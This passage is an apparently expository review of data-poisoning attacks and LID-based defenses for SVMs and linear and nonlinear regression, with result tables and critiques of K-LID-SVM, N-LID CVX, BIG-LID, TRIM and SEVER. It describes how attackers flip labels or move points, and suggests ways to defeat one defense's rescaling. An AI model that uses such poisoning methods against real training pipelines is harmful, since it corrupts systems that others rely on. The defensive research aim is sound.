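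Three more attacks change features but not labels. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, describes PA, which moves a point in the direction that most increases the trained SVM's error on validation data. RA, the restrained attack, moves malicious points toward harmless ones. CG, the coordinate greedy attack, changes one feature at a time to make a malicious point look harmless while keeping the total change small. Only PA attempts the two-level problem of choosing poison for its effect after training, and it handles one point at a time.

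K-LID-SVM had three rivals, none of which needs examples of poison:

- **LS-SVM**, the least-squares SVM from 1999, replaces the SVM's penalty with a squared one. In an ordinary SVM, points safely on the correct side have no effect on the boundary. In LS-SVM every point has some effect, which limits how far a few bad points can move it.
- **LN-SVM**, from *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011), assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong and adjusts the kernel values to match. The tests set that chance at 15 percent.
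- **CURIE**, from 2016, clusters the data and deletes points that are far from the rest of their cluster once the label counts as an extra coordinate. Weerasinghe and colleagues tested it only against the feature attacks.

The comparison includes no simpler neighbour check, such as relabelling each point by a vote of its neighbours.

The journal version is *Defending Support Vector Machines Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2021), whose title no longer mentions distributed classifiers. A survey, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021), reports the same five flipping attacks and 10 percent average improvement for it as the preprint does. The error rates here come from the preprint's tables and match those in the 2019 thesis. The public code, *LID SVM*, demonstrates the defense against alfa on a toy data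 set and links to the other data and attacks.

### Results against flipped labels

The next table averages the error rates, in percent, over the six data sets.

| Attack | No defense | K-LID-SVM | LS-SVM | LN-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.8 | 18.6 | 22.1 | 25.3 |
| Nearest | 20.3 | 17.9 | 20.7 | 28.9 |
| Farfirst | 31.3 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 33.7 |
| Alfa | 31.4 | 27.2 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Alfa-tilt | 33.5 | 28.2 | 28.6 | 36.6 |

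K-LID-SVM had a lower average error than the undefended SVM in all 30 combinations of attack and data set, though on MNIST with random flips the difference was only 0.02 points. It was the best of the four methods in 21 combinations, LS-SVM in eight, and LN-SVM in one.

The preprint's abstract reports an average error reduction of 10 percent. In the tables, error under the flipping attacks falls from 27.4 to 23.7 percent, a drop of 3.8 percentage points, or 14 percent of the original error.

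Farfirst did almost exactly as much damage as alfa, although it needs no search. Flipping a point far from the boundary creates a lot of slack. In the earlier example, w·x + b was 3 and the slack rose to 4. For a point close to the boundary, with w·x + b at 0.2, the slack rises only to 1.2, which may explain why nearest did no more harm than random flips.

The averages hide large differences between data sets, as the results for alfa-tilt show.

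| Data set | No defense | K-LID-SVM | LS-SVM | LN-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.1 | 6.6 | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| Acoustic | 43.9 | 40.7 | 43.8 | 43.0 |
| Ijcnn1 | 32.6 | 27.1 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| Seismic | 33.9 | 30.3 | 31.9 | 46.2 |
| Splice | 30.5 | 26.6 | 30.6 | 43.3 |
| OMNeT | 42.8 | 37.7 | 22.8 | 33.4 |

K-LID-SVM had its clearest success on MNIST. An SVM makes almost no errors there without poison, so the attack caused nearly all of the 17.1 percent error rate, and K-LID-SVM removed almost two-thirds of it. On Acoustic, K-LID-SVM lowered the error rate by about 3 percentage points but left it above 40 percent, which is too high to be of much use in a two-class problem.

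On OMNeT, K-LID-SVM cut the error by 5 percentage points and LS-SVM cut it by 20. LS-SVM's error was lower under alfa-tilt than under random flips, where it was 27.85 percent. The attacker chose the alfa-tilt flips to harm an ordinary SVM, and they apparently do not harm LS-SVM in the same way. An attacker who targeted LS-SVM or K-LID-SVM might well do more damage.

The lead over LS-SVM depends on MNIST. Across the other five data sets and all five flipping attacks, both methods average 27.6 percent, against 30.9 percent with no defense. LS-SVM, which dates from 1999 and uses no information about the poison, therefore did as well on those data sets as a method that used the distributions of clean and poisoned points.

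Some of the MNIST figures for the competing defenses look doubtful. The tables list the same error for LS-SVM under both alfa and alfa-tilt, 16.76 percent, and the same error for LN-SVM under both, 17.00 percent. Yet the two attacks evidently flipped different labels, since the undefended SVM's error was 14.34 percent under one and 17.13 percent under the other. A copying error could explain the repeated figures.

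### Results against altered features

The gains against feature attacks were smaller. Averaged over the three attacks and six data sets, K-LID-SVM reduced error from 19.0 to 17.0 percent, compared with 17.2 for LS-SVM and 18.2 for CURIE. K-LID-SVM was the best method in nine of the 18 combinations. On OMNeT it was slightly worse than no defense under RA (18.89 against 18.20 percent) and CG (18.70 against 18.02). Each difference is about three of the data set's 455 points, and the tables give no measure of chance variation.

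The attacks often did little damage. On MNIST, error stayed near 1 percent under all three attacks, even with 30 percent of the data poisoned. By contrast, Ramirez and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Biggio and others in which a single inserted point raised an SVM's error on MNIST to between 15 and 20 percent. The low error in the K-LID tests may therefore reflect weak attacks or an easier setting, and the MNIST results are weak evidence of how well the defense works.

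The largest gain came on Seismic under RA, where K-LID-SVM lowered the error, averaged over all poisoning rates, from 24.77 to 18.24 percent. The attack raised the undefended SVM's error by only 5.4 points between poisoning rates of 0 and 30 percent. If that error was highest at 30 percent, it was at least 19.4 percent with no poison, which is already above K-LID-SVM's average. So part of the gain cannot come from removing the effect of the poison.

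A likely source of the gains is the constant C. Every weight below 1 lowers the effective C for that point, which reduces the penalty for failing to fit its label. The experiments on Seismic, Acoustic and Splice used a C of 1,024, which penalizes training errors heavily. Weerasinghe and colleagues chose one C for each data set by cross-validation and kept it at every poisoning rate. An ordinary SVM with a lower C might have matched some of the reported gains, but the experiments did not test this. A lower C does not always help, however. On Acoustic, the uniformly low weights from plain LID increased the error.

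### The radio surveillance case

The OMNeT data comes from a simulation in which listening posts, built from software-defined radios, try to distinguish malicious transmitters from civilian ones. Encryption hides the content of messages, so the classifier uses 39 measurements of the traffic. For each transmitter, the posts average message length, reception time and the gap between messages over each five-minute interval of an hour, which gives 36 numbers. The other three are carrier frequency, bandwidth and bit rate. An attacker could break into a listening post and flip labels, or poison the features by changing how the malicious transmitters behave.

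Five listeners either send all their data to a central SVM or train locally and exchange only their support vectors, the points that determine the boundary. Under alfa attacks, the distributed version transmitted 44 percent less data and its accuracy was 3.07 percent lower on average. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the distributed training problem only approximates the central one and because LID estimates are less stable on small samples. Splitting 364 training points among five listeners leaves about 73 each.

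The experiment divided the poisoned data at random, so every listener probably received some. Weerasinghe and colleagues treat this as the worst case, but an attacker who controls one listener could poison all of its data. That listener's K-LID values would then come mostly or entirely from poisoned points, even if the overall poisoning rate was 20 percent.

### How the defender could learn the distributions

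Weerasinghe and colleagues run their experiments in a setting they call "grey-box", where the defender does not know which attack produced the poison but has the K-LID distributions of clean and poisoned points. The published algorithm derives these distributions from the contaminated training set, with the flipped and unflipped points already separated. Anyone who had that separation in practice could correct the labels. The experiments therefore measure, under favourable conditions, how much information K-LID carries about poison and how much a weighted SVM gains from it.

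Even under these conditions, the signal weakens as poison becomes more common. In Weerasinghe's thesis, the curves for clean and flipped points in Splice overlap so much at a poisoning rate of 30 percent that most points get a similar low weight. Better knowledge of the distributions would not help, because the defender already knew them.

The preprint proposes three ways to do without the true distributions but tests none of them. One is to simulate an attack by altering some of the training data and measuring the K-LID of the altered points. This is practical, but it assumes the simulated poison resembles the real one. Farfirst flips the labels of points deep inside a class, where the cross-class ratio should be extreme, while nearest flips those at the edge, where clean points may have similar ratios. Weights learned from one attack could be badly wrong for the other. The distributions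 also change with the poisoning rate, which the defender does not know, and any real poison already in the data would contaminate the examples of clean points.

A defender could also assume the distributions from experience with similar data. K-LID values depend on γ, k and the batch size, so the defender would need to have used the same settings before, on data close enough to the new data.

The third is to have an expert label some points as clean or poisoned. This could work well for images with flipped labels, since a person can see that a picture of a 7 is labeled 1. Radio traffic is harder to label. Weerasinghe and colleagues argue that experts cannot filter high-dimensional communication data, because people cannot easily make sense of it, and an expert labeling even a sample would face the same difficulty.

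## Linear regression experiments: weights from a comparison with neighbours

K-LID-SVM needs known examples of poison to set its weights. In their 2020 paper on linear regression, Weerasinghe and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement. They compared each point's LID with the LIDs of its neighbours and turned the comparison into weights in two ways. N-LID LR uses the distributions of clean and poisoned values, as K-LID-SVM does. N-LID CVX uses only the values themselves, so a defender could run it without knowing which training points are poisoned.

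### The ratio and the local outlier factor

N-LID is the mean LID of a point's k nearest neighbours divided by the point's own LID, so it is close to 1 when a point resembles its surroundings. Weerasinghe's thesis lists eleven LID values for the poisoned point with an N-LID of 2.89 and its ten neighbours. Only one assignment of these values gives that ratio, with a LID of 5.22 for the poisoned point and a mean of 15.07 for its neighbours. The high N-LID therefore comes from the point's low LID, whereas BIG-LID looks for a high LID.

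Three of the ten neighbours have LIDs of 4.83, 5.06 and 5.62, and the other seven have LIDs above 13. The thesis does not identify the three, but they may be other poisoned points. That would fit the idea that clustering lowers the LID of poisoned points in these experiments.

Weerasinghe and colleagues modelled N-LID on the local outlier factor. In the simplified version that Anderberg and colleagues describe, the density at a point is one divided by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is 4 for the point and 2 for each of its neighbours, the densities are 0.25 and 0.5, and the outlier factor is 0.5 divided by 0.25, or 2. The full version replaces any distance to a neighbour that is smaller than the neighbour's own k-th distance with that k-th distance, then averages over all k neighbours. The replacement makes the result more stable.

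N-LID has the same form as the local outlier factor but does not measure density. Doubling every distance around a point halves its density and leaves its LID unchanged, so a point in an unusually empty spot can have an outlier factor of 2 and an N-LID of 1. Anderberg and colleagues later built an outlier score that combines distances with LID. It outperformed the local outlier factor, its simplified version and a plain nearest-neighbour score in tests on more than 800 data sets. Weerasinghe and colleagues did not test the local outlier factor as a source of weights, so we cannot tell from their results whether dimension works better than density for this purpose.

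### From the ratio to a weight

N-LID LR, which Weerasinghe and colleagues treat as a baseline, follows the same recipe as K-LID-SVM with N-LID in place of cross-class K-LID. The fitted curve is

β = 0.5 (1 − tanh(a · N-LID − b)).

The weights run from 1 down to 0, with no floor of 0.1.

Weerasinghe and colleagues then noticed that poisoned points generally had larger N-LID values than clean ones, so any curve that falls as N-LID rises should help. To build one, the defender rescales the N-LID values of the training set so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. For a rescaled value v, the paper gives two curves:

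concave: β = 1 − v²

convex: β = 1 − √(2v − v²).

At v = 0.5, the concave weight is 0.75 and the convex weight is about 0.13. Weerasinghe and colleagues also tried a linear curve. They describe its weight as 1 for the smallest N-LID and 0 for the largest, but the formula they print, 1/v, is undefined at v = 0 and equals 1 at v = 1. The table uses 1 − v, which matches their description.

| Rescaled N-LID (v) | Concave weight | Linear weight | Convex weight |
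|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The convex curve suppresses more poison than the concave curve, but it also suppresses much of the clean data, which the concave curve protects. The convex curve gave lower error on four of the five data sets, by margins from 9 percent on the loan data to 58 percent on the house data. N-LID CVX is ridge regression with these convex weights.

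Weerasinghe and colleagues say that N-LID CVX makes no assumptions about the attack, which is true only of the algorithm once it is running. They decided that high N-LID was suspicious after looking at poisoned data, and they chose the convex curve based on its results against the same two attacks used in their main comparison. If poisoned points had low N-LID, the curve would give them the highest weights.

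In ridge regression, the low weights in N-LID CVX strengthen the penalty on large coefficients as well as reducing the influence of suspected poisoned points. Halving every weight changes the fitted model in exactly the same way as doubling λ, the constant that sets this penalty. Weerasinghe and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation on clean data, although their defender is supposed to have none. They did not test an undefended model with a larger λ, so some of the benefit may come from the stronger penalty.

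### One extreme point can change every weight

The rescaling depends only on the smallest and largest N-LID in the training set. Suppose the values run from 0.5 to 3, a typical clean point has an N-LID of 1, and a poisoned point has 2.5. Their rescaled values are 0.2 and 0.8, and their convex weights are 0.40 and 0.02, so the clean point counts 20 times as much as the poisoned one.

Adding a single point with an N-LID of 10.5 increases the range from 2.5 to 10. The rescaled values shrink to 0.05 and 0.2, and the weights become 0.69 and 0.40. The clean point now has less than twice the weight of the poisoned point, although neither has moved.

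An attacker could easily cause this by placing two poisoned points almost on top of each other. Their LIDs would be near zero, and dividing by a number near zero gives a very large N-LID. The defense would give these two points almost no weight, but they would keep it from down-weighting the rest of the poison. Near-duplicates in ordinary data could have the same effect by accident. Ranking the N-LID values, or capping the largest ones before rescaling, would limit the damage.

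The rescaling causes a smaller problem when there is no poison, because the defense still gives a weight of zero to the clean point with the largest N-LID.

### The attack and the data

The attack comes from *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. The attacker in the tests knows the clean training data and the model's settings, and proceeds as follows.

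1. The attacker copies randomly chosen training points and changes their responses, the numbers the model should predict. Inverse flipping replaces y with 1 − y. Boundary flipping rounds 1 − y to 0 or 1. A response of 0.3 becomes 0.7 under inverse flipping and 1 under boundary flipping.
2. The attacker trains ridge regression on the clean and poisoned points together.
3. For each poisoned point in turn, the attacker calculates which small change would most increase the model's error on clean validation data. Training leaves the slope of the loss at zero, and requiring it to stay at zero as the point moves shows how the coefficients will shift.
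4. The attacker moves the point in that direction, keeps every value between 0 and 1, and retrains.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 until the error stops changing.

The attacker solves the two-level problem for undefended ridge regression and never takes the N-LID weights into account. Poisoning rates ran from 0 to 20 percent, with 210 poisoned points added to 840 clean ones at the highest rate. Weerasinghe and colleagues also tried an optimization-based attack by Tong and others, but left it out because it barely raised the error even at 20 percent.

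| Data set | Features | Training points | Quantity to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 274 | 840 | Sale price |
| Loan | 88 | 840 | Interest rate on a peer-to-peer loan |
| OMNeT | 111 | 502 | Risk that a radio transmitter is malicious |
| Grid | 12 | 840 | Stability of a simulated electrical grid |
| Machine | 6 | 125 | Relative performance of a computer |

The OMNeT data come from the same radio simulation as in the SVM experiments, with measurements from the three listeners nearest each transmitter. Weerasinghe and colleagues assigned each transmitter an artificial risk score according to its position in the feature space.

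### Huber regression, RANSAC and TRIM

All three rival defenses use residuals, the differences between true and predicted responses. Huber regression squares small residuals, as ordinary regression does, but makes the loss grow only linearly for large ones. With the threshold at 1, a residual of 10 adds 19 to the loss instead of 100. This works well when a few points have wrong responses, but less well when those points also have extreme features, because they can pull the fitted surface toward themselves until their residuals are small.

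RANSAC (random sample consensus) fits a model to a small random sample and counts how many of the other points lie close to it. It repeats this many times and keeps the model with the most points close to it. The method relies on drawing at least one sample free of poison. A linear model with 6 features has 7 coefficients, and at a poisoning rate of 20 percent, 7 random points are all clean about one time in five. The model for the house data has 275 coefficients, and the chance that 275 random points are all clean is less than one in 10²⁶.

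TRIM, a defense against poisoning designed by Jagielski and colleagues, alternates between fitting a model to a subset of the data and replacing that subset with the points that have the smallest residuals under the model. It continues until the loss stops changing. The defender must specify how many points to keep, and the right number is the number of clean points, which is 840 in a dataset of 840 clean and 210 poisoned points.

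Jagielski and colleagues proved a guarantee for a model trained on the best possible subset. If the poison is a fraction α of the clean data, the model's error on some group of (1 − α) of the clean points is at most 1/(1 − α) times the loss of a model trained without poison. At a poisoning rate of 20 percent, α is 0.25, so the bound is 1.33 times the clean loss for some three quarters of the clean points. The theorem does not limit the error on the rest. TRIM finds only a local optimum, so it may not reach the subset that the guarantee covers.

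A practical weakness of TRIM is that the user must choose how many points to keep. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, poisoned three data sets at 4 percent and ran TRIM with guesses of the poisoning rate from 0 to 10 percent. Error rose when the guess was too low, because poison remained, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed useful clean points. They then proposed a version that searches for the right fraction.

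### A correction to the earlier TRIM results

Jagielski and colleagues reported that TRIM kept error within 1 percent of an unpoisoned model's. The published algorithm starts from a random subset of the data. Weerasinghe and colleagues examined the public code and found that the experiments placed the poisoned rows after the clean ones, and that TRIM started from the first n rows, where n was the number of clean points. TRIM therefore started from exactly the clean data.

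Weerasinghe and colleagues shuffled the rows before running TRIM. The starting point matters because the first model determines which residuals are large. If poison has skewed that model, some clean points will have larger residuals than some poisoned ones, and TRIM will discard the clean points and refit to the rest. After shuffling, TRIM still helped on four data sets but raised the error on OMNeT by up to 32 percent.

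### Results

The table gives the change in mean squared error relative to undefended ridge regression, based on the average error over poisoning rates from 0 to 20 percent. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Data set and attack | N-LID LR | N-LID CVX | TRIM | RANSAC | Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, boundary | −87.3% | −66.8% | −38.1% | +53.3% | +99.8% |
| House, inverse | −84.2% | −67.7% | −70.4% | +61.8% | +47.0% |
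| Loan, boundary | −7.5% | −12.2% | −1.6% | +33.4% | +22.2% |
| Loan, inverse | −4.8% | −8.6% | −0.7% | +22.6% | +23.9% |
| OMNeT, boundary | −20.5% | +0.3% | +31.8% | +20.4% | +28.6% |
| OMNeT, inverse | −29.4% | −3.5% | +6.8% | +61.6% | +7.2% |
| Grid, boundary | −4.3% | −2.8% | −6.7% | −5.9% | −7.2% |
| Grid, inverse | −0.9% | −0.1% | −1.0% | −1.1% | −2.1% |
| Machine, boundary | −80.6% | −76.1% | −86.2% | −70.2% | −35.6% |
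| Machine, inverse | −71.6% | −76.6% | −62.0% | −83.4% | −39.6% |

N-LID CVX had lower error than TRIM in six of the ten tests, without needing to know how much poison there was. It did best on House and Machine, removing between two-thirds and three-quarters of the error. On OMNeT it barely reduced the error, while N-LID LR cut it by 21 and 29 percent. The N-LID values there evidently carried some information about the poison, but the convex curve made poor use of it.

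Knowing the distributions did not always help. On Loan, N-LID CVX beat N-LID LR under both attacks, perhaps because its lower weights removed more poison or because they strengthened the ridge penalty.

RANSAC and Huber regression doubled the error in the worst case on the three data sets with many features, and reduced it on the two with few. Jagielski and colleagues had also found that both methods could do worse than no defense. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that the error rose because poisoned points do not stand out in high-dimensional noise. For RANSAC, a simpler explanation is that a clean sample is hard to draw.

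The table does not show how close the defended models came to clean performance. The paper says the boundary attack raised undefended error on House by 25.6 percent. That cannot be right if N-LID LR then cut the average error by 87 percent, because the defended error would be far below the error without poison. The paper probably means that error rose by 25.6 times the clean error. If it rose steadily to that level, it would average about 14 times the clean error over the whole range of poisoning rates. N-LID LR would reduce this average to about 1.8 times the clean error. N-LID CVX, with a 67 percent cut, would reduce it to about 4.6 times, which would still leave the model badly damaged.

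On the same reading, the inverse attack on Grid raised error by only 1 percent. Huber regression's 2.1 percent improvement there would then exceed the attack's whole effect, so part of it would have to come from a better fit to the clean data.

For the radio data, Weerasinghe and colleagues also measured the effect on individual risk scores. With 20 percent boundary-flipped poison and no defense, scores changed by 50 percent for 10.8 percent of the transmitters and by at least 10 percent for nearly half. With N-LID LR, no transmitter's score rose by more than 10 percent. They don't report these figures for N-LID CVX, the version a defender could use without examples of poison.

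The weights can also be used to train other models. Weerasinghe and colleagues trained a neural network on data poisoned to attack ridge regression, multiplying each point's loss by its N-LID LR weight. The network's error stayed almost constant as the poisoning rate rose to 20 percent. This experiment tests whether the weights transfer to a new model, but not whether they would protect the network from poison crafted against it.

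### The cost of the defenses

Without poisoned data, all the defenses had about the same error as undefended ridge regression. Weerasinghe and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If the response is a linear function of the features, every clean point carries information about the same few coefficients, so a representative half of the data gives nearly the same model as all of it. Grid, for example, has 840 points for 13 coefficients. A defender can then use the convex curve with little loss of accuracy, even though it gives a weight of only 0.13 to a point halfway along the scale.

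Even in linear regression, the training data has limited redundancy. House has only about three training points per coefficient, and Müller and colleagues found that removing too many points raised error on data sets that included versions of House and Loan. In nonlinear regression, where each region of the data may hold information found nowhere else, the Melbourne group later found that discarding clean points could do more harm than leaving the poisoned points in.

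N-LID CVX was the fastest defense in eight of the ten tests. On House under the boundary attack, it took 11 times as long as plain ridge regression, compared with 20 times for TRIM, 36 for RANSAC and 122 for Huber regression. On Grid, Huber regression was the fastest, taking 12 to 23 times as long as plain ridge, while N-LID CVX took 61 to 86 times as long.

The advantage comes from computing N-LID only once, while TRIM and RANSAC refit the model repeatedly. It may not hold on larger data sets, because a direct neighbour search compares every pair of points, which means about 350,000 pairs for 840 points and 500 billion for a million. Searching within random batches would reduce the number of comparisons but make the LID estimates rougher.

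### Why this poison may be easy to find

Both versions of the attack begin with a large change in the response, and the gradient steps tend to make the points more extreme. Jagielski and colleagues showed that the gradient pushes a poisoned response farther from the original regression line and observed that the most effective poisoned points lie near the corners of the permitted range. Poisoned points that gather in a few corners could form tight clusters with low LID and high N-LID, the pattern that N-LID CVX depends on.

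Large response changes can also be easy to resist without LID. Müller and colleagues tested an attack that keeps a point's features and moves its response to the opposite end of the range. On data about doses of the blood thinner warfarin, a poisoning rate of 2 percent raised the mean absolute error of ridge regression from 8.49 to 10.99, but that of Huber regression only from 8.40 to 8.46. The version of the warfarin data that Jagielski and colleagues used has 167 features, so a large number of features does not by itself make Huber regression fail. It probably failed on House, Loan and OMNeT more because of the altered features and the higher poisoning rates.

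An attacker who wants to stay hidden has little reason to use such extreme values. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues note that defenses that reject extreme values can detect the older attacks. They built less conspicuous poison that gets past TRIM and Huber regression.

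## Nonlinear regression experiments: combining influence with local dimension

BIG-LID, the 2021 defense for nonlinear regression, looks for high LID among the training points that most affect the model's error on a separate validation set. The name stands for "Balanced Information Gaussian – Local Intrinsic Dimensionality".

Ridge regression can fit a curve if the user first replaces each point's features with a longer list of nonlinear functions of those features, such as powers or bell-shaped functions centred in different places. Weerasinghe and colleagues used this kind of model in their experiments. BIG-LID can also protect other models that accept sample weights, including neural networks, but the published results are for ridge regression.

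### Why LID alone was not enough

N-LID CVX could give much of the clean data low weights without much harm because linear data is redundant. Data from a curved relationship is less redundant. If only three training points lie near a peak in the curve, a model cannot learn the peak's height from the rest of the data.

The other difficulty is that poisoned points are a small minority, so their LID values are hard to see in the distribution for the whole training set. Suppose the logarithm of LID follows a bell curve centred on 1.0 for clean points and 1.6 for poisoned ones, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, so that typical LIDs are 2.7 and 5.0. A log LID of 1.6 is about seven times as common among poisoned points as among clean ones. If 10 percent of the data is poisoned, a point with that value has only a 45 percent chance of being poisoned. If half the data were poisoned, the chance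 would be 88 percent.

Weerasinghe and colleagues therefore look for a smaller group with closer to equal numbers of poisoned and clean points, and apply LID only to that group.

### The algorithm

1. The defender trains the model on all the data with equal weights.
2. For each training point, the defender calculates how quickly the validation error would change if the point moved slightly. The size of this gradient is the point's influence.
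3. The defender keeps a fixed number of the most influential points, skipping any already on the suspect list.
4. The defender takes the LIDs of these points, calculated beforehand, and fits a mixture of two bell curves (Gaussians) to their logarithms.
5. Points that probably belong to the high-LID curve join the suspect list.
6. The defender gives every suspect the same low weight, retrains the model and measures its validation error.
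7. The defender repeats steps 2 to 6 for a set number of rounds and keeps the retrained model with the lowest validation error.

Step 2 uses the chain rule. If z is a training point, θ the model's parameters and E the validation error, then

∇E(z) = (effect of z on θ) × (effect of θ on E).

The attacker makes the same calculation to decide where to move the poisoned points. In the experiments, the influential points included a substantial share of the poisoned points, as step 3 requires, but also many clean ones. Weerasinghe and colleagues say that influence alone could not separate poisoned points from clean ones.

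The influence filter may depend on a limit to how far the attacker can move a poisoned point. If the attacker has found the best position for the point, moving it slightly does not increase the error, so its gradient is close to zero and the point looks harmless. A point stopped by the limit still has a large gradient, because the error would keep rising if the point could go further. Without a limit, some of the most damaging points might never reach the LID step.

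Step 4 assumes that the logarithms of LID are normally distributed within each group. Weerasinghe and colleagues justify this with a theorem that the maximum likelihood estimate of LID is approximately normal when it uses many neighbours. But the theorem describes sampling error at a single location, and the true LID also varies between locations. The main evidence for the assumption is therefore that normal distributions appeared to fit the experimental data.

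Repeating the process can expose poison that the first round misses. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a defense that deletes suspicious points and retrains the model. In six of 48 attacks on a spam filter, error was still unusually high after two rounds, at up to 13.5 percent, because the model classified some poisoned emails correctly until other poison was removed. A third round lowered the error to at most 7.4 percent in all six cases.

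Repetition also adds clean points to BIG-LID's suspect list. By the eightieth round, the list contained more than half of the poisoned points in all three data sets. BIG-LID added most of these early, but it kept adding clean points at a steady rate. This is expected because step 4 divides each new group in two even after most of the detectable poison is gone.

A relatively small share of the clean points ended up on the list, but this matters because there are so many clean points. At a poisoning rate of 10 percent, a list with 54 percent of the poisoned points and only 6 percent of the clean ones would be half clean. Choosing the model with the lowest validation error lets the defender return to an earlier round, before the clean points on the list did too much harm.

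### Why low weights worked better than deletion

Weerasinghe and colleagues also tried deleting the samples they suspected were poisoned. The error rose overall, because losing the clean samples among them raised it more than removing the poisoned ones lowered it.

A small example shows why a low weight can be safer. Suppose a single training point, with a response of 1, determines the height w of one bump in the curve. With weight β and ridge penalty λ, training minimizes β(w − 1)² + λw², which gives

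w = β / (β + λ).

If λ is 0.01, the height is 0.99 at full weight and 0.91 at a weight of 0.1. Deleting the point reduces the height to zero. A low weight has little effect here because no other point conflicts with this one. In a crowded region, such as the earlier example with nine clean points and one poisoned point, a weight of 0.1 removes most of the poisoned point's effect.

The same formula applies to poisoned points, so one that is alone in its region of the feature space would keep about nine-tenths of its effect there, even after BIG-LID correctly identified it.

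### The attack and the results

The attacker knows the clean training data, the nonlinear functions and the ridge penalty, but does not account for BIG-LID. They move copies of clean points, within the limit ε described earlier, to increase the error on another validation set. Weerasinghe and colleagues separately tested an attacker who does account for BIG-LID.

Keeping poison close to real data makes sense against a nonlinear model. Müller and colleagues tested poison in the far corners of the feature space, which works well against linear regression. Even at a poisoning rate of 10 percent, it raised a neural network's mean squared error only from 0.051 to 0.055, because the network could fit both the poison in the corners and the real data.

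With 10 percent poison and no defense, mean squared error rose by 24.4 percent on House, 28.8 percent on Heart Disease and 7.4 percent on Appliances. With BIG-LID, the rise stayed below 5 percent on House and Appliances at poisoning rates up to 6 percent. The paper gives no such limit for Heart Disease.

The House result is more informative than the Appliances result. If damage grew in proportion to the amount of poison, 6 percent poison would have raised the undefended error by about 15 percent on House but only 4.4 percent on Appliances. The increase on Appliances might therefore have stayed below 5 percent without any defense.

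The attack was also fairly mild, since a 24.4 percent rise in mean squared error means the typical error grew by about 12 percent. By comparison, the attack by Müller and colleagues that moves responses to the opposite end of their range doubled the mean squared error of most models with only 4 percent poison, averaged over 26 data sets. BIG-LID's results apply to poison that does moderate damage while staying close to clean data.

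Weerasinghe and colleagues also varied the ridge penalty λ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁴. The attack did less damage as λ grew, which they attribute to the model becoming more nearly linear. But a very large λ also shrinks the coefficients toward zero, so the training data hardly affect the model. Such a model is difficult to poison but may predict poorly, and the percentage rise in error may not show how poorly.

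BIG-LID's low weights also strengthen the ridge penalty, as the weights in N-LID CVX do, but the effect is probably small. Removing nearly all the weight from a fifth of the points is equivalent to raising λ by about a quarter, which is tiny compared with the range of λ in this test.

### TRIM, DUTI and SEVER

BIG-LID had lower error than five other defenses in most tests. TRIM, RANSAC and Huber regression usually did worse than no defense. The other two, DUTI and SEVER, rely on influence or gradients, so they resemble BIG-LID's first stage.

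| Defense | What makes a point suspicious | What the defender needs | What happens to suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-LID | High influence and high LID | A validation set | Low weight |
| TRIM | A large residual | The number of clean points | Deletion |
| DUTI | Changing its label helps the model match trusted points | Trusted points | Expert review |
| SEVER | An unusual gradient | The share of points to delete | Deletion |

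*Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) introduced DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items). The defender supplies a few points that experts have checked. The algorithm looks for the smallest changes to the training labels that make the retrained model fit both those points and the changed labels. It ranks the changed points by how suspicious they are and proposes a correction for each, which an expert can review.

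Weerasinghe and colleagues instead used DUTI's ranking as a filter, training only on the n least suspicious points, where n is their symbol for the number of clean points. This gave DUTI information that a real defender would lack, but it meant deleting the other points without review. DUTI was also designed for wrong labels, while the attack in these tests changes features.

Zhang and colleagues also found a weakness in influence that may affect BIG-LID. They drew 100 points from a sine curve, turned one of its peaks upside down by changing 24 labels, and supplied three trusted points near one side of that peak. DUTI found wrong labels across the whole peak. A simple influence measure found only those near the trusted points and missed about half. BIG-LID recalculates influence after each round, which may help, but it could still miss poison in regions where the validation set has few points.

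SEVER looks for a direction in which many training points jointly pull the model. After training, the defender calculates the gradient of each point's loss, subtracts the average gradient, and finds the direction in which the results vary most. The defender then deletes the points whose gradients extend farthest along that direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the resulting error bound does not grow with the number of features, provided the clean data has few extreme values.

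In the ridge regression tests in its own paper, SEVER deleted points in four rounds, each time removing half as many as the attacker had added. It therefore deleted about twice as many points as were poisoned, so even perfect detection would have removed some clean data. On drug activity data with 10 percent poison, SEVER still reduced mean squared error to 1.42, compared with at least 1.51 for the rival defenses and 1.23 for a model trained on clean data. With enough poison, most of the rival defenses did worse than no defense because they deleted mainly clean points.

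The comparison with BIG-LID doesn't separate how well each method identifies suspect points from what it then does with them. TRIM, SEVER and the adapted version of DUTI all delete suspect points, and deleting them raised BIG-LID's error too. The other methods might have done much better if Weerasinghe and colleagues had given suspect points a low weight instead.

TRIM's poor results also depend on the type of attack. Jagielski and colleagues had already warned that ordinary robust regression can miss poison that resembles clean data. Weerasinghe and colleagues suspect that TRIM failed in their tests because it removed clean points. But TRIM can protect nonlinear models well against large changes in the response. Müller and colleagues proposed iTrim, a version of TRIM that tries increasing guesses of the poisoning rate and stops when the training error no longer falls sharply. With 2 percent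 poison in the warfarin data, the mean absolute error of nonlinear ridge regression rose from 8.41 to 10.98, and iTrim brought it back to 8.41.

### The role of the validation set

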